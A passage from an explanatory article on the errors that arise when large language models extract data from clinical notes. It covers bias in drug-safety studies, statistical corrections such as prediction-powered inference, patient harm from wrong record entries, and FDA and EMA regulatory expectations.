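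The model's safety filter also blocked three of the 1,020 Maryland notes on every run because they mentioned violence or self-harm. That hardly affects a search for nursing-home residents, but a study of self-harm would lose some of the patients it needs.

Drug-safety studies look for rare events, so false cases can hide a real risk. Suppose a side effect occurs in 20 of 10,000 patients on a new drug and in 10 of 10,000 on an older one. The model would flag about 517 and 508 patients, a difference that could easily be chance. If people then reviewed all the flagged notes, 18 and 9 true cases would remain, and the doubled risk would be visible. Drug-safety teams should therefore choose a sensitive model and pay for the review. *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care* adds that manual checks should include rare and difficult cases, since a model can miss uncommon side effects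 even when its overall results look accurate.

### Correcting the estimates

If researchers know a model's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct a prevalence estimate:

true prevalence = (extracted prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85, or the correct 10%. When a condition is rare, the formula is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. Suppose the true prevalence is 1% and the team believes that specificity is 0.95. If specificity is really 0.94, the corrected estimate is 2.2%, more than double the true value. If it is really 0.96, the estimate is slightly below zero.

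The formula can also worsen the bias caused by unequal errors. In the example of the drug with no effect, specificity was 0.95 in one group and 0.92 in the other, and the extracted risk ratio was 1.2. A team that applied the average specificity, 0.935, to both groups would get a corrected ratio of 1.39. If the team measured specificity separately in each group, the corrected ratio would be 1.0.

A more flexible correction uses a random sample of notes that people check by hand. Prediction-powered inference, a method published in 2023, takes the model's estimate from all the notes and adds the human estimate minus the model's estimate on the sample. Suppose a model flags a condition in 13.5% of 10,000 notes. In a random sample of 500, it also flags 13.5%, but people find the condition in 10%. The corrected estimate is 13.5% + (10% − 13.5%) = 10%.

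| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 13.5% | ±0.7 points |
| 500 hand-checked notes alone | 10% | ±2.6 points |
| Both combined | 10% | ±2.1 points |

The estimate from the model's labels alone looks the most precise, but its interval excludes the true value. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that treating predictions as observations can shift an estimate and understate its uncertainty, even when the predictions are accurate. Here, combining the model's labels with the hand-checked ones improves the estimate about as much as hand-checking 750 notes instead of 500.

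The same approach works for comparisons between groups, and because it compares human and model results directly, it can remove bias caused by unequal errors. The gain in precision depends on the quality of the labels. Xie and colleagues extended the method to survival analysis and tested it by hiding most of their chart reviews. With about 15% of patients fully checked, the interval for autoimmune disease was only 6% narrower than the interval from the checked patients alone. In simulations with 10% of outcomes checked, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 91% to 95% of the time.

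*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with a related method, design-based supervised learning, on short non-clinical texts. On average, both methods came closer to a reference analysis than a small expert sample did. Design-based supervised learning performed better overall but varied more between datasets.

Missed cases are the hardest errors to correct because a random sample contains so few of them. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a set of job postings in which 13% should have had a label, and a model missed 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the whole correction depends on them. In the trial example, a random sample of 500 charts from the unflagged patients would include a missed patient about half the time at best. Researchers can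 check more of the charts that are likely to contain misses, but they must then weight the sample to account for this.

The correction also assumes that the reviewers are right. At Johns Hopkins, it would have lowered a roughly accurate prevalence estimate to the reviewers' 4.5%. A sample from one hospital, or from before a change of model, may not represent the errors at other hospitals or after the change.

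*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect labels instead of using human labels. The method requires researchers to account for errors the labels share, for example by adjusting for the length or style of the text. This is difficult with language models because they often make the same mistakes.

### Records that clinicians read

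A research estimate averages over many patients, but a wrong entry in a medical record affects the patient it belongs to. Missed allergies and wrong doses are probably the most dangerous errors. If a model misses a penicillin allergy, the prescribing software gives no warning, and the doctor has no reason to think one is missing. The patient, or a pharmacist who asks about allergies, is the most likely to notice the error.

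A pharmacist would probably question a metformin dose of 5,000 mg, but not 500 mg once a day for a patient who actually takes it twice a day. A false diagnosis is easier to spot because the patient may see it in the record, but other clinicians may copy it into later notes before that happens.

Error rates alone are a poor measure of danger. In MIMIC-Note-Extract, about 15% of patients had at least one error in the discharge medications, but that figure doesn't separate minor errors from dangerous ones. The HIV chatbot team described earlier came closer to measuring severity by scoring its most critical fields separately.

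Formal harm grades come from studies of summarization rather than extraction. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, examined summaries that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote of 100 emergency visits. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained hallucinations, 47% left out relevant information and 33% had no errors. The mean potential harm of an error was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more.

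Even when the average is low, one serious error per 100 visits would add up to 500 a year in a department with 50,000 visits. The scores also don't transfer directly to extraction, because many of the hallucinations were in the section on the patient's plan, where a model can invent more than it can in a field for a drug name. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to classify errors in summaries and assess their clinical harm, which developers could adapt to extracted fields.

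The harms documented so far are wrong registry answers, missed cases and biased estimates. None of these studies reports a patient injured by an extraction error. That is weak evidence that such injuries don't happen, because the studies did not track patient outcomes, and an incident report about a wrong dose may not record that software filled in the field.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance on health records as evidence for drug approvals asks companies that use an algorithm to describe in the study protocol how it extracts data from free text and how they validated the algorithm. The European Medicines Agency's 2024 paper on AI makes the company applying for approval responsible for showing that its models and data are fit for purpose. Neither agency sets a minimum accuracy, so a company has to justify its error rates for the question it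 is studying.

The rules for software used in clinical decisions depend on what the software does. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, which favours tools that show the source sentence. In the European Union, software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally counts as a medical device, and most such software must be assessed by an outside body. The EU's AI Act adds requirements on data quality and human oversight for these devices, from August 2027 at the earliest. A research extraction tool may therefore come under medical device law if a hospital starts using its output for drug alerts.
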